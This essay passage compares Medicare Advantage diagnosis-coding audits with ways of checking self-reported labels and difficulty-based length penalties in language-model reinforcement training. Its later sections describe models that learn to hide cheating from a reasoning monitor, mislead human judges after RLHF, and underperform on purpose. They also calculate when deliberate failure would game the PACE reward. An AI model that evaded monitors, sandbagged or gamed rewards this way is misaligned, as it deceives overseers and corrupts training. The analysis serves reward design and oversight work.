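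CMS announced the expansion on 21 May 2025, according to Marshall (2025) in *CMS Makes Significant Updates to and Expands Scope of Medicare Advantage RADV*. It planned to audit all eligible contracts, increase its coders from 40 to about 2,000, and finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. CMS missed that deadline, as it had only just begun the audits for 2020 by then. The expansion did reach many contracts, though. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* reports that the audits for 2019 covered about 550 contracts.

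Auditing nine times as many contracts makes each contract far more likely to be audited but, judging by the table of expected refunds, achieves little if CMS recovers money only for the errors in its sample.

### The extrapolation rule and the court decision against it

CMS tried to fix this in 2023 with a rule that allowed it to extrapolate audit findings, starting with payment year 2018. The government expected to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years, according to Healthcare Dive. That was small compared with the roughly $17 billion a year that federal estimates attribute to unsupported diagnoses, as cited in AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*.

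The rule also dropped the "fee-for-service adjuster", which would have reduced refunds to allow for errors in traditional Medicare's own data. Insurers have a serious argument for keeping it. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code but only 90 have diabetes, and the disease adds $3,000 a year to a person's costs. The average extra cost per code is then $2,700, and Medicare pays plans based on that average. A plan with the same error rate receives $270,000 for 100 codes, which covers its 90 real cases. If an auditor takes back $27,000 for the ten false codes, the plan is underpaid.

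The argument for the adjuster covers a plan's errors only up to traditional Medicare's error rate, so it wouldn't excuse a plan with 20 or 30 false codes in every hundred. According to the National Law Review, CMS replied that the legal requirement behind the adjuster didn't apply to audits, and that the flat cut for coding intensity already accounted for coding differences across the industry.

Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 a federal judge in Texas vacated the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), the judge found that CMS's reasons for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those in its 2018 proposal, so insurers had not had a proper chance to comment on them. The judge also objected that applying the rule back to 2018 increased the harm to insurers. The retroactive part was the least useful for deterrence,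 because a penalty adopted in 2023 can't change what an insurer reported five years earlier unless the insurer expected it.

The decision rested on procedural grounds, so CMS can propose extrapolation again. Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025) calls the decision the possible "start of another long road".

The government has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al* lists the case as number 25-11293. In a CMS memo of 27 January, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026) told insurers that their feedback had led to several refinements in the audits. RISE's *CMS update* reports that CMS will continue auditing and will obey the court's order while it remains in effect.

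For the 2020 audits, insurers had until 28 August 2026 to submit records, but CMS had not yet decided whether to extrapolate, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. An insurer could therefore know that CMS would audit it but not whether it stood to lose thousands of dollars or millions. CMS had not made the kind of advance commitment in Kuhn and Siciliani's model.

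CMS proposed further changes to RADV on 16 November 2026, after asking for ideas in February in its *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*. CMS estimates that the changes would bring in an average of $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). It could hardly collect that much from sampled errors alone. With 200 members sampled from each of 550 contracts, it would have to recover over $80,000 per sampled member, but Medicare pays plans an average of only about $17,600 per member a year. CMS therefore almost certainly assumed extrapolation in its estimate.

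Investors seem to have taken the proposal seriously. Two days later, Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's fell 10%, according to a promotional news release cited in EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026), though other news may have contributed. CMS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule.

### What the inspector general's audits find

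The inspector general's office recommends refunds, and CMS decides whether to collect them. In September 2026 the office released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin that found almost $180 million in overpayments for 2020 and 2021 (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). HumanaChoice's share was $131 million (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*), and UnitedHealthcare's was at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*).

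An audit of a Humana contract in Louisiana for 2017 and 2018 shows how the office chooses its samples. The auditors started with 6,323 enrollee-years (one enrollee-year is one member in one year) with a diagnosis from one of eight groups at high risk of miscoding. According to RISE, the groups were acute stroke, heart attack, embolism, sepsis, and lung, breast, colon and prostate cancer. The auditors then drew a random sample of 240 enrollee-years.

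| Audit | Enrollee-years with unsupported diagnoses | Overpayment in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanaChoice, 2015–2016 | 157 of 210 (75%) | $480,295 | at least $27.3 million |
| Humana in Louisiana, 2017–2018 | 218 of 240 (91%) | $553,049 | at least $10.5 million |

The Louisiana figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025).

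Insurers dispute both individual findings and the method. In the audit that used two kinds of refund, Humana disagreed with the findings for 33 of 206 enrollee-years, so 173 would remain even if it was right about all 33. HumanaChoice also disputed the method and the estimated total in its audit. More money is at stake in the objection to the method, because an insurer that defeats extrapolation avoids nearly the whole refund without defending a single diagnosis. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) connects the Louisiana audit to the lawsuits over CMS's power to extrapolate.

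### Why these error rates don't describe all diagnoses

The auditors found that 91% of the diagnosis codes they checked at the Louisiana plan were unsupported. They chose codes where they already expected errors, so the percentage does not apply to all of the plan's diagnoses.

In an audit from May 2026, the office examined 97 members who had a code for acute stroke on a doctor's record but no matching hospital record that year. None of the 97 codes had support, and the office estimated $462 million of potential overpayments for 2021, according to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*. People having a stroke normally go to hospital, so most of these codes probably referred to strokes from earlier years. Because the office selected cases with this mismatch, the 100% error rate shows that its selection rule is very good at finding false codes but doesn't measure how often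 plans report them.

In July 2026 UnitedHealth published a figure that seems to contradict the inspector general's findings, though both could be correct. According to *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Parduhn, 2026), the company said an external review had found that patients' medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits. Suppose an insurer reports 100,000 diagnoses, 2,000 of them in high-risk groups. If 90% of those 2,000 are false and 1.5% of the rest are, the total is 3,270 false diagnoses, and the insurer can truthfully say that almost 97% are supported. An audit targeting only the high-risk groups would find a 90% error rate.

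The targeted audit is better for recovering money, but a random sample is better for learning how common false labels are. In this example, a random sample would need about 30 checks to find each false diagnosis, while the targeted audit finds nine in every ten checks. Another drawback of targeting is that insurers who know which codes auditors prefer can search for extra diagnoses under other codes.

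### Evidence that audits deter

Recovered money can be a poor measure of an audit programme, because successful deterrence leaves little to recover. Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) provides the best evidence on this, from Medicare's recovery audits of hospitals. Private contractors reviewed past claims and earned a share of the payments they took back. Much of their work was checking whether patients had needed to be admitted.

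Every dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, and the rest from refunds. Shi found no evidence that the affected patients became less healthy, which suggests that the hospitals had mostly cut admissions of little value.

The audits also raised hospitals' administrative costs, mainly at the beginning. Part of the increase went into technology for judging whether an admission was necessary. The $24 to $29 figure compares Medicare's savings with Medicare's own spending, so the return to society was lower.

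These results don't transfer directly to diagnosis codes. Preventing an unnecessary admission saves the resources used to treat the patient, while correcting a false diagnosis mostly moves money from an insurer to the government. The penalty for hospitals was also stronger than RADV's. A hospital that lost its payment for an admission had already paid for the patient's care, so it could end up worse off than if it had never admitted the patient. An insurer that refunds the payment for a false diagnosis only gives back extra income. This difference may explain why hospitals responded to checks on individual claims, although Shi's study doesn't test that.

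No comparable estimate exists for RADV, and its history gives little reason to expect a large effect. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* (2026), MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said that the payment system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", because plans have to code aggressively to stay competitive. If the November proposal succeeds in making plans code more cautiously, CMS will collect less than its estimated $9 billion.

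### Whistleblowers and settlements

An auditor who sees only records will miss a false diagnosis that someone has documented well. Employees may know that it is false, and the False Claims Act pays them to come forward. A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf usually receives 15% to 30% of any recovery. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

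Under triple damages, a company that gains $10 million by lying stands to lose $30 million, leaving aside the penalties per claim. Lying therefore stops being profitable on average once the chance of being caught and held liable reaches one in three. If the company only had to refund the money, that chance would have to be 100%. But the law covers only knowing falsehoods, not honest mistakes that happen to raise the payment.

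Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examined four sets of successful whistleblower cases against Medicare fraud. The settlements totalled about $1.9 billion, and Leder-Luis estimated that the deterrence from these cases saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. This ten-to-one ratio fits Shi's finding that most of the benefit comes from changed behaviour. But successful cases with large settlements are unlikely to be typical, so the average lawsuit probably deters much less.

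Large penalties can also exceed what a company can pay. In August 2026 The Villages Health, which runs clinics for a retirement community in Florida, agreed to a $542 million settlement. The Department of Justice had accused it of inventing diagnosis codes for its Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024, according to *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Parduhn, 2026). *For 4 Years, The Villages' Top Health Provider Allegedly Filed False Medicare* (Tiarsmith, 2026) recounts that the company had reported itself to the government and then filed for bankruptcy. The settlement came about two years after the last of the alleged false codes, compared with 13 years for some RADV reports. But when a company is bankrupt, its creditors may bear much of the cost instead of the people who chose the codes.

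A developer can reward a model for reporting its own misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5-Thinking to follow its answer with an account of any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. The model often admitted to misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and training modestly improved its honesty. A developer could use the same method to ask a model whether a label it chose was true. Someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest, so it adds to an auditor's evidence but can't replace the auditor.

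### How many rollouts to check

Developers can often avoid Medicare's problem by checking every label. GRPO already attempts each problem several times, which provides evidence of its difficulty, and AdaCtrl used these attempts to score every tag. A length limit such as TNT's also applies to every non-thinking response. When each check needs a person or an expensive model, developers have to check a sample of labels instead.

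Published training experiments have not compared audit rates for self-labels, so the rest of this discussion of sampling is inferred from how GRPO works. Extrapolating from a sample, which makes such a difference in Medicare, would work badly here. Suppose an auditor checks a tenth of the "exceptional" labels and finds 30% of them false. If each false label gains 2 points, the program could recover the total by deducting 0.6 points from every "exceptional" rollout. An insurer facing such a deduction can work out which of its labels are false and stop reporting them, but the optimiser can't, because it responds to each rollout's score and the deduction lowers the scores of true and false labels equally. The model would learn to write "exceptional" less often even when the label was right.

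A limited number of checks could be more effective if the developer stopped training the model on unchecked labels. The developer could check every label in a tenth of the groups and, in the other groups, leave the label's tokens out of the update while still training on the rest of the response. The model would then learn directly about choosing labels only from checked cases. In the routine/exceptional example, with checks that catch 80% of false labels, a penalty of just over half a point would be enough to favour true labels, compared with 23 points under ordinary scoring with a 10% audit rate.

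This would leave some effects of a false label in place. In the unchecked groups, the lighter penalty under "exceptional" would still weaken the incentive for careful work. Training on other tokens also changes the parameters that produce the label. A developer would need to test how much these effects matter.

### Who supplies the correct label

An estimate of difficulty from repeated attempts is noisy. Suppose a problem counts as easy if the model solves it at least half the time, and the model's true success rate on it is 60%. In 16 attempts, the model has about a 14% chance of solving it fewer than eight times, in which case the program will punish a correct "easy" label. With 64 attempts, the chance of this error falls to about 4%. A developer could also leave labels near the threshold unpunished, since mislabeling those problems does little harm.

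When a person or a second model judges the label, they should use evidence from outside the response if possible. A judge that reads only the model's explanation of why a case is exceptional relies on evidence from the party being scored, as a RADV coder does, and training will reward explanations that convince the judge.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on rewards that reflected human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than before training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks, although the models had not improved at either. The experiment tested answers rather than self-labels, but a reviewer who must approve an "exceptional" label from a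 written justification faces the same problem.

### How quickly the penalty arrives

In training, a penalty counts only against the rollout that receives it, whereas an insurer's managers can connect a refund with something the company did years earlier. If a human check takes a day and the model has been updated hundreds of times by then, subtracting points from today's rollouts won't discourage yesterday's false label. The training program has to either hold the rollout back until the check is finished or store it and train on it later, when the updated model may no longer produce anything like it.

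False labels can also spread quickly while a developer waits to check them. In Gan and colleagues' run without a length limit, most of the rise in apparent hidden reasoning came within 200 training steps. An audit that took that long would have described a model that training had already changed. Holding back a small number of rollouts for checking is therefore probably better than checking many late.

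### When the model learns the auditor's blind spots

A check that catches 80% of false labels on average may catch nearly all of some kinds and hardly any of others. Training then removes the kinds it catches and lets the others become more common. Suppose 20% of a model's "exceptional" labels are false. Nine tenths of these are crude, and the auditor catches 90% of them. The rest come with a plausible justification, and the auditor catches only 10% of them. The auditor therefore finds that 16.4% of the labels are false. If training replaces all the crude false labels with plausible ones, the auditor finds only 2%, although 20% of the labels are still false.

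Training experiments have produced models that conceal their cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. A second model monitored its reasoning and often spotted the cheating, because the first model wrote down its plans. When the researchers penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model cheated less at first. With enough training, it learned to cheat without writing down its plans, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

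A developer can limit this risk by applying a second check, which never affects the reward, to a random sample of labels. If the check used for penalties finds fewer false labels but the second check doesn't, the model is probably learning to evade the first. The two checks must use different evidence, or they may miss the same false labels. For example, if the first is based on the model's justification, the second could use fresh attempts at the problem. The developer must also avoid tuning training or selecting runs based on the second check's results, since this would gradually make it part of the reward.

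## Taking the classification away from the agent

External classification takes some or all of the choice of label away from the agent, whereas an audit leaves that choice in place and tries to remove the incentive to lie. The mildest version keeps the agent's labels but ignores those from sources that are easy to abuse. A stricter version computes the category from data the agent doesn't produce, such as a survey of patients. The strictest gives the decision to an independent classifier, which may be a person, a second model or a formula. Medicare has mostly tried the mildest version, while AI developers often start with a formula.

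### Diagnoses that Medicare will no longer count

On 26 January 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews (those not tied to a visit) in risk scores starting in 2027. Patil and Graham, in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*, put the expected cut at 1.53% of payments, or over $7 billion. That is about a third of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to heavier coding in 2026.

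CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) finalized the change in April, with an exception for members who switch insurers. The exception presumably exists because the new insurer has no record of the member's earlier visits to link a diagnosis to. Under it, insurers can still profit from searching the records of people who join from a competitor.

The final rule's estimated effect, 1.53%, matches the January figure by coincidence. The January figure assumed a new payment formula and no exception. CMS then dropped the new formula. Under the existing one, the exclusion would have cut scores by 1.78% without the exception, so the exception reduces the cut by about a seventh. The 1.78% is very close to Fiedler's estimate of 1.8% for 2021.

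The rule doesn't test whether any diagnosis is true. DLA Piper's *CMS proposes to exclude unlinked diagnoses from Medicare Advantage risk adjustment* (2026) warns that the rule may eliminate the only source of some serious and chronic diagnoses. A plan can still get such a diagnosis counted if a doctor sees the patient and records it, which is arguably what Medicare wants. But the rule also makes it more profitable to arrange visits mainly to record diagnoses. Insurers that own doctors' practices, which already code more heavily, are best placed to arrange them.

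CMS (2026) expected the exclusion to cost the most for insurers that make the most use of unlinked reviews, so it is better targeted than the flat 5.9% cut. The saving is still small compared with the general rise in coding. CMS expects what it calls the underlying coding trend to raise average risk scores by 2.50% in 2027, and about seven months of growth at that rate would cancel the saving.

### MedPAC's broader restriction

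MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that Medicare also ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments. MedPAC would exclude them from traditional Medicare's data as well, so that the weights and the scores are based on the same kinds of evidence. It would also use two years of diagnoses instead of one, and then apply a coding adjustment large enough to remove any remaining difference. The law lets CMS cut scores by more than the required minimum of 5.9%, but CMS has never done so.

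The second year of data helps because much of the coding gap comes from true diagnoses that traditional Medicare's doctors leave out. Suppose these doctors record a chronic condition in 80% of years and a private plan records it in 95%. With one year of data, the plan appears to have 19% more patients with the condition. If a diagnosis in either of two years counts, and omissions are independent from year to year, the recording rates rise to 96% and 99.75%, and the difference falls to 4%.

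Using two years of data would not prevent false diagnoses and could encourage them, because one false report would raise payments for two years. MedPAC's proposal therefore also needs its other two parts, or better audits.

Removing whole categories seems to have reduced the coding difference more so far than removing sources. MedPAC estimates that the V28 payment formula, which has a shorter list of codes, reduced the difference by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years over which Medicare phased it in. The total, almost nine points, is several times the effect of excluding unlinked reviews. But plans now receive nothing extra for members who really have the dropped conditions.

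### Health data that insurers don't report

A payer could ask patients about their health instead of relying on diagnoses reported by insurers. In 2025, McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues proposed using patient surveys in Medicare's risk adjustment to limit the incentive to report more diagnoses. An insurer can't add a condition to a survey answer by searching old records.

Surveying all 35 million members would be expensive, but Medicare could survey a sample from each plan and use the answers to correct the plan's average score. If a plan's diagnoses imply an average of 1.12 and its members' answers imply 1.02, Medicare could multiply every member's score by 1.02 ÷ 1.12. The plan would still receive more for sicker members, but reporting more diagnoses for everyone would no longer raise its total payment.

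Sampling error limits this approach. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, a survey of 400 members estimates the plan's average with a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the 4% excess that MedPAC projects for 2026. A survey of 10,000 members would reduce the error to 0.01, but many plans don't have that many members. Patients also misremember diagnoses. If payment depended on the answers, insurers would also have a reason to influence them, for instance by reminding members of their conditions shortly before the survey.

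### Finding inflated categories with known false labels

A payer that wants to drop the most abused categories has to find them first. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (Enache and Rose, 2026) proposes finding them by tracking how soon new diagnoses appear. The method estimates differences in coding, not payment.

The method takes people who don't have a given diagnosis, plots the share who acquire it during a year, and measures the area under the curve. Suppose 2%, 4% and 6% of private plan members have the new code after one, two and three quarters, against 1%, 2% and 3% in traditional Medicare. The areas are 0.12 and 0.06 quarters, so the average private member carries the new code for about 11 days of the year and the average traditional member for about 5.5. The gap grows if a plan codes more people or does so earlier, so it can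 reveal a change in behaviour soon after Medicare introduces a new formula.

A variant tests for exaggerated severity. Medicare pays for only one of three grades of dementia per person. If diagnoses of the most severe grade increase relative to the mildest faster in private plans than in traditional Medicare, the plans may be moving patients to a higher grade.

Testing such methods is difficult because Medicare's data don't record which diagnoses are false. Enache and Rose therefore built software that simulates patients from the conditions that people aged 65 and over reported in a national health survey, then adds false diagnoses and marks them as false. Their tests used a private group and a traditional group, each with a million simulated people. The researchers inflated a heart-rhythm diagnosis by 20% to 30% per period in the private group and by 5% in the traditional group. They also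 deleted up to 15% of the traditional group's diagnoses to imitate careless recording.

The new estimate rose with the amount of upcoding and hardly changed with the deletions. A measure resembling MedPAC's demographic estimate hardly changed with the upcoding, because only two of 115 condition categories were inflated, but it rose as traditional Medicare's records became less complete. This is a fair illustration of how an average can hide abuse of a few categories. It is weaker evidence that the new method would work on real plans, because both simulated groups came from the same population. Real private members may get a diagnosis sooner because they are sicker or see a doctor earlier.

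Enache and Rose also offer a correction for incomplete records, but it looks too strong for uncommon conditions. It estimates the share of lasting diagnoses that traditional Medicare drops from one year to the next and adds it to every point on the traditional curve. The dropped share is a fraction of people who have a condition, whereas the curve is a fraction of everyone, so adding them mixes denominators. In the example above, a 10% share would raise the traditional figure from 5.5 days to about 33, and traditional Medicare would seem to be the one coding too much. The main simulations used the uncorrected estimate.

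### Setting the penalty from the solve rate

In training, a program can classify a problem by how often the model solves it. AdaCtrl uses that solve rate to check the model's own tag, but several other methods use no tag. They count the correct answers among the rollouts for a problem and penalise length more heavily when the count is high.

Feng and colleagues give PACE the following reward:

reward = correctness − w × (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest), with w = 1 − cos(π × solve rate ÷ 2).

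Correctness is 1 or 0, and the shortest and longest lengths are those in the problem's group of rollouts. For a problem with a solve rate of 0.9, w is 0.84, so the longest response scores only 0.16 if it is correct. For a problem with a solve rate of 0.2, w is 0.05, so the longest response scores 0.95 if it is correct. The reward therefore creates a strong incentive to shorten answers to the first problem and almost none to shorten answers to the second.

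Other methods adjust the length penalty for difficulty in different ways. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) introduce the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which is proportional to a problem's solve rate. *The Overthinker's DIET* does the same and also uses the solve rate to set a target length. *Apriel-Reasoner* penalises only responses that approach the maximum length, and on hard problems it relaxes the penalty only for correct answers. In *DeepCompress*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compare a problem's solve rate with the recent average over all problems. Correct answers earn more for being short if the solve rate is above that average, and more for being long if it is below.

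| Method | Weight on length at a solve rate of 0.9 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ALP, DIET | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Apriel-Reasoner, correct answers | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Apriel-Reasoner, wrong answers | 1 | 1 |
| PACE | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| DeepCompress, if the average is 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 (favours long answers) |

These weights are relative to each method's own scale, so only the comparison along a row is meaningful.

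GRPO can distort length penalties. If a program adds the penalty to the correctness reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation, the penalty's effect depends on how much correctness varies within the group. *The Overthinker's DIET* shows that this weakens the penalty on problems the model solves about half the time and strengthens it on problems the model always or never solves.

ALP illustrates the problem because its penalty is tiny. If the penalty is 0.0000001 times the number of tokens times the solve rate, then 10,000 extra tokens on a problem solved half the time lower the reward by 0.0005, which moves the advantage by only about 0.001. When all the attempts succeed, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales that small difference up to a full-sized advantage. The same happens when all the attempts fail, because ALP keeps a small penalty even then.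 The model is therefore pushed about as hard to shorten its attempts on problems it can't solve as on problems it always solves.

*The Overthinker's DIET* avoids this by standardising correctness and length separately before combining them with the chosen weight. PACE sets the weight to zero when every attempt fails, which removes the pressure on unsolved problems but leaves the distortion elsewhere.

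### Accuracy and length

All five projects report much shorter responses with little or no loss of accuracy. The table gives averages for four of the trained models, each measured on its own project's benchmarks.

| Method and model size | Accuracy of comparison model | Accuracy with method | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIET, 1.5 billion parameters | 48.6% | 50.2% | −41% |
| PACE, 1.5 billion | 53.2% | 57.3% | −47% |
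| PACE, 7 billion | 68.9% | 69.5% | −56% |
| DeepCompress, 7 billion | 46.0% | 48.7% | −17% |

Xiang and colleagues found that ALP cut token use by about half. With ALP, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before.

Most of these comparisons can't show that sorting by solve rate caused the gain. The DIET and PACE models had extra training that the comparison models lacked, and PACE also gave its model the opening steps of each solution early in training. *Apriel-Reasoner* has the cleanest test, because it trained the same 15-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with a fixed penalty and once with one based on solve rate.

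| Benchmark | Fixed penalty | Solve-rate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The solve-rate penalty was more accurate on all four benchmarks, but its answers were somewhat longer. The largest gain was on a benchmark with only 30 problems. On the hardest of these problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%, and both correct and wrong attempts were longer, as intended.

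Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on problems that their starting models had failed to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model got 13.8% right with DeepCompress, 9.9% with a fixed length penalty and 11.9% with a fixed length bonus, which used more than twice as many tokens as DeepCompress. The two tests support sorting more strongly than *The Halt Vector* did, where one global penalty beat separate budgets for each problem. Neither test compares the solve rate with an honest self-label, so they can't show what designers lose by taking the label away.

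### When failing on purpose would pay

The solve rate still depends on the model's own behaviour. A model could make an easy problem look harder by failing it on purpose, which would reduce the penalty on its other attempts. The calculations below are original and derived from the published formulas.

PACE uses groups of eight attempts. If all eight are correct, w is 1. If one fails, the solve rate falls to 7/8 and w to 0.805. The group loses one point for the failure but saves 0.195 points times the sum of the attempts' relative lengths, where the shortest attempt counts as 0 and the longest as 1. The failure therefore raises the group's total only if the relative lengths add up to more than 5.1, an average of 0.64.

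With evenly spread lengths, they add up to 4, and the total falls from 4 points to 3.78. If one answer is short and the other seven are equally long, they add up to 7, and the total rises from 1 point to 1.37. So deliberate failure can raise the total, but only when most of the answers are nearly as long as the longest one.

Even then, ordinary training wouldn't reinforce it. GRPO credits each rollout with its own score, and a failed attempt scores at most 0, while every correct attempt in the group scores at least 0.195. The failure therefore has the lowest advantage in its group, however much it raises the other attempts' scores. A developer who chose between training runs by average reward could still favour a model that fails some easy problems, because the average includes those higher scores.

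The other formulas leave less to gain from failing on purpose. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, one failure reduces the penalty on the remaining attempts by less than a point in total, whatever the size of the group, and the failed attempt still gets the full penalty for its own length. DeepCompress deducts two points for turning a correct answer into a wrong one, and its length reward never exceeds 0.2. PACE is vulnerable because its weight rises faster than the solve rate near the top of the scale. A designer can fix this by using a straight line instead of a cosine.

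An agent can also game PACE without failing. One very long correct answer widens the range the program uses to measure the others, so their relative lengths shrink towards zero. Here too, the long answer itself scores badly, so GRPO discourages it.

The danger is greater when a program measures difficulty once and uses the result later. Suppose one failure in the measuring round lowers w from 1 to 0.805 for all later attempts, whose relative length averages 0.5. Each later attempt then scores about 0.1 points higher, so after 11 attempts the gains exceed the reward lost by failing. If the measuring round carries no reward, failing loses nothing. Training updates wouldn't connect the failure with the later gains, but a model that understood the procedure could.

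Models have failed on purpose in other settings. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), some models gave wrong answers to multiplication problems after reading that they would lose their ability to multiply if they scored high. They learned of this reason to fail from documents they were given, whereas a model in training would have a similar reason only if it knew how its solve rate affects its penalty. It is therefore sensible to leave the scoring formula out of the training prompt and to measure difficulty again using the attempts being scored.

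The link between solve rate and penalty is also useful because if shorter answers start to cause errors, the solve rate falls and the penalty automatically relaxes. A program that froze each problem's difficulty to prevent gaming would lose this protection.

### What an outside classifier can't see

Many tasks have no answer that a program can verify, so they have no solve rate. For these tasks, a developer can ask a person or a second model to classify each case. The classifier usually knows less than the agent that worked on the case, and its mistakes matter most when the lenient category is rare. Suppose 10% of cases belong in a lenient "exceptional" category and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both kinds of case. It correctly labels 9% of all cases "exceptional" and wrongly gives another 9% the same label, so half of the "exceptional" labels are false even though nobody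 tried to cheat.

In that example, the classifier mislabels one case in ten. If agents always label exceptional cases correctly, their own labels are less accurate than the classifier's only when they mislabel more than 11% of routine cases.

In Bastani and colleagues' study of hospital infections, hospitals outside the strict states reported about 63,900 infections a year, so a classifier that was wrong about a tenth of them would make roughly 6,400 errors. The high estimate of false "present on admission" labels was 10,817 and the low one about 3,600, so the classifier would be more accurate than the hospitals under the high estimate and less accurate under the low one. A less accurate classifier might still be worth having, because a hospital that can't choose the label or influence the classifier can avoid the penalty only by preventing infections.

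That last condition is hard to meet when the classifier reads what the agent wrote. In the routine/exceptional example, a false label was worth 2 points. Suppose a classifier accepts 10% of routine cases as exceptional when the agent describes them plainly, and 40% when the agent stresses every complication. The slanted description then adds an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points per case. External classification has removed 70% of what the agent could gain by mislabelling, but training will reinforce whatever wording produces the remaining 30%.

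Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment with human approval suggests this could happen in practice, since a classifier's decision about a label is a form of approval. An AI scribe that drafts doctors' notes could likewise slant them in the same direction across thousands of visits.

A developer can prevent this by classifying the case from the task alone, before the agent starts, or by using the solve rate of a different model that gains nothing from the result. Both methods remove the agent's influence but discard information, because some complications appear only once the work is under way, and a problem that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

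## Penalties that ignore the label

A penalty that is the same for every category, such as 5 points per error, removes the gain from mislabelling no matter how often an agent errs, and nobody has to check the labels. To see the drawback, suppose an agent earns 2 points for each case it takes and makes errors in 10% of routine cases and 50% of exceptional ones.

| Penalty per error | Average score, routine case | Average score, exceptional case |
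|---|---|---|
| By true label (10 or 2 points) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Same for all (5 points) | +1.5 | −0.5 |

With true labels, the agent scores equally well on both kinds of case. With the single penalty, it scores better by refusing exceptional cases, although its work is no worse than before. A penalty of 4 points would bring the score on exceptional cases back to zero, but a routine error would then lose only 4 points instead of 10, which weakens the reason to be careful. Raising the reward for every case wouldn't help much either, because an agent with limited time would still prefer routine cases.

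A model in training usually can't choose its tasks, and GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so a low average score on hard tasks does no harm by itself. It does harm when the model can decline. Suppose the model responds to an exceptional case eight times. It declines four times and scores 0 each time, succeeds twice and scores 2 each time, and fails twice and scores −3 each time. The four responses that tried average −0.5, so the update favours declining. If an error lost 2 points instead of 5, failures would score 0, the responses that tried would average +1, and the update would favour trying.

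### When Medicare paid plans by demographics

Medicare paid private plans in roughly this way during the 1980s and 1990s. It multiplied a county rate by a score based mainly on a person's age, sex and disability, and whether they lived in an institution or received Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A plan couldn't raise that score by recording diagnoses. MedPAC notes that Medicare initially set the payments at 95% of its spending in the traditional programme, because it expected plans to be more efficient and wanted taxpayers to share the savings.

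The savings didn't appear, partly because healthier people joined the plans. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who moved to private plans had medical costs 20% to 37% below those of similar people who stayed. Demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in people's costs, so plans could gain a lot by attracting healthy people.

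Plans had to accept everyone in their area who applied, but they could aim their advertising at healthy people. Sick members also tended to leave. Brown and colleagues found that good health predicted satisfaction more strongly in private plans than in traditional Medicare, and that the sickest members were the most likely to switch back. Plans may have treated healthy members better, or sick people may have disliked restrictions on which doctors they could see.

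### What changed when diagnoses counted

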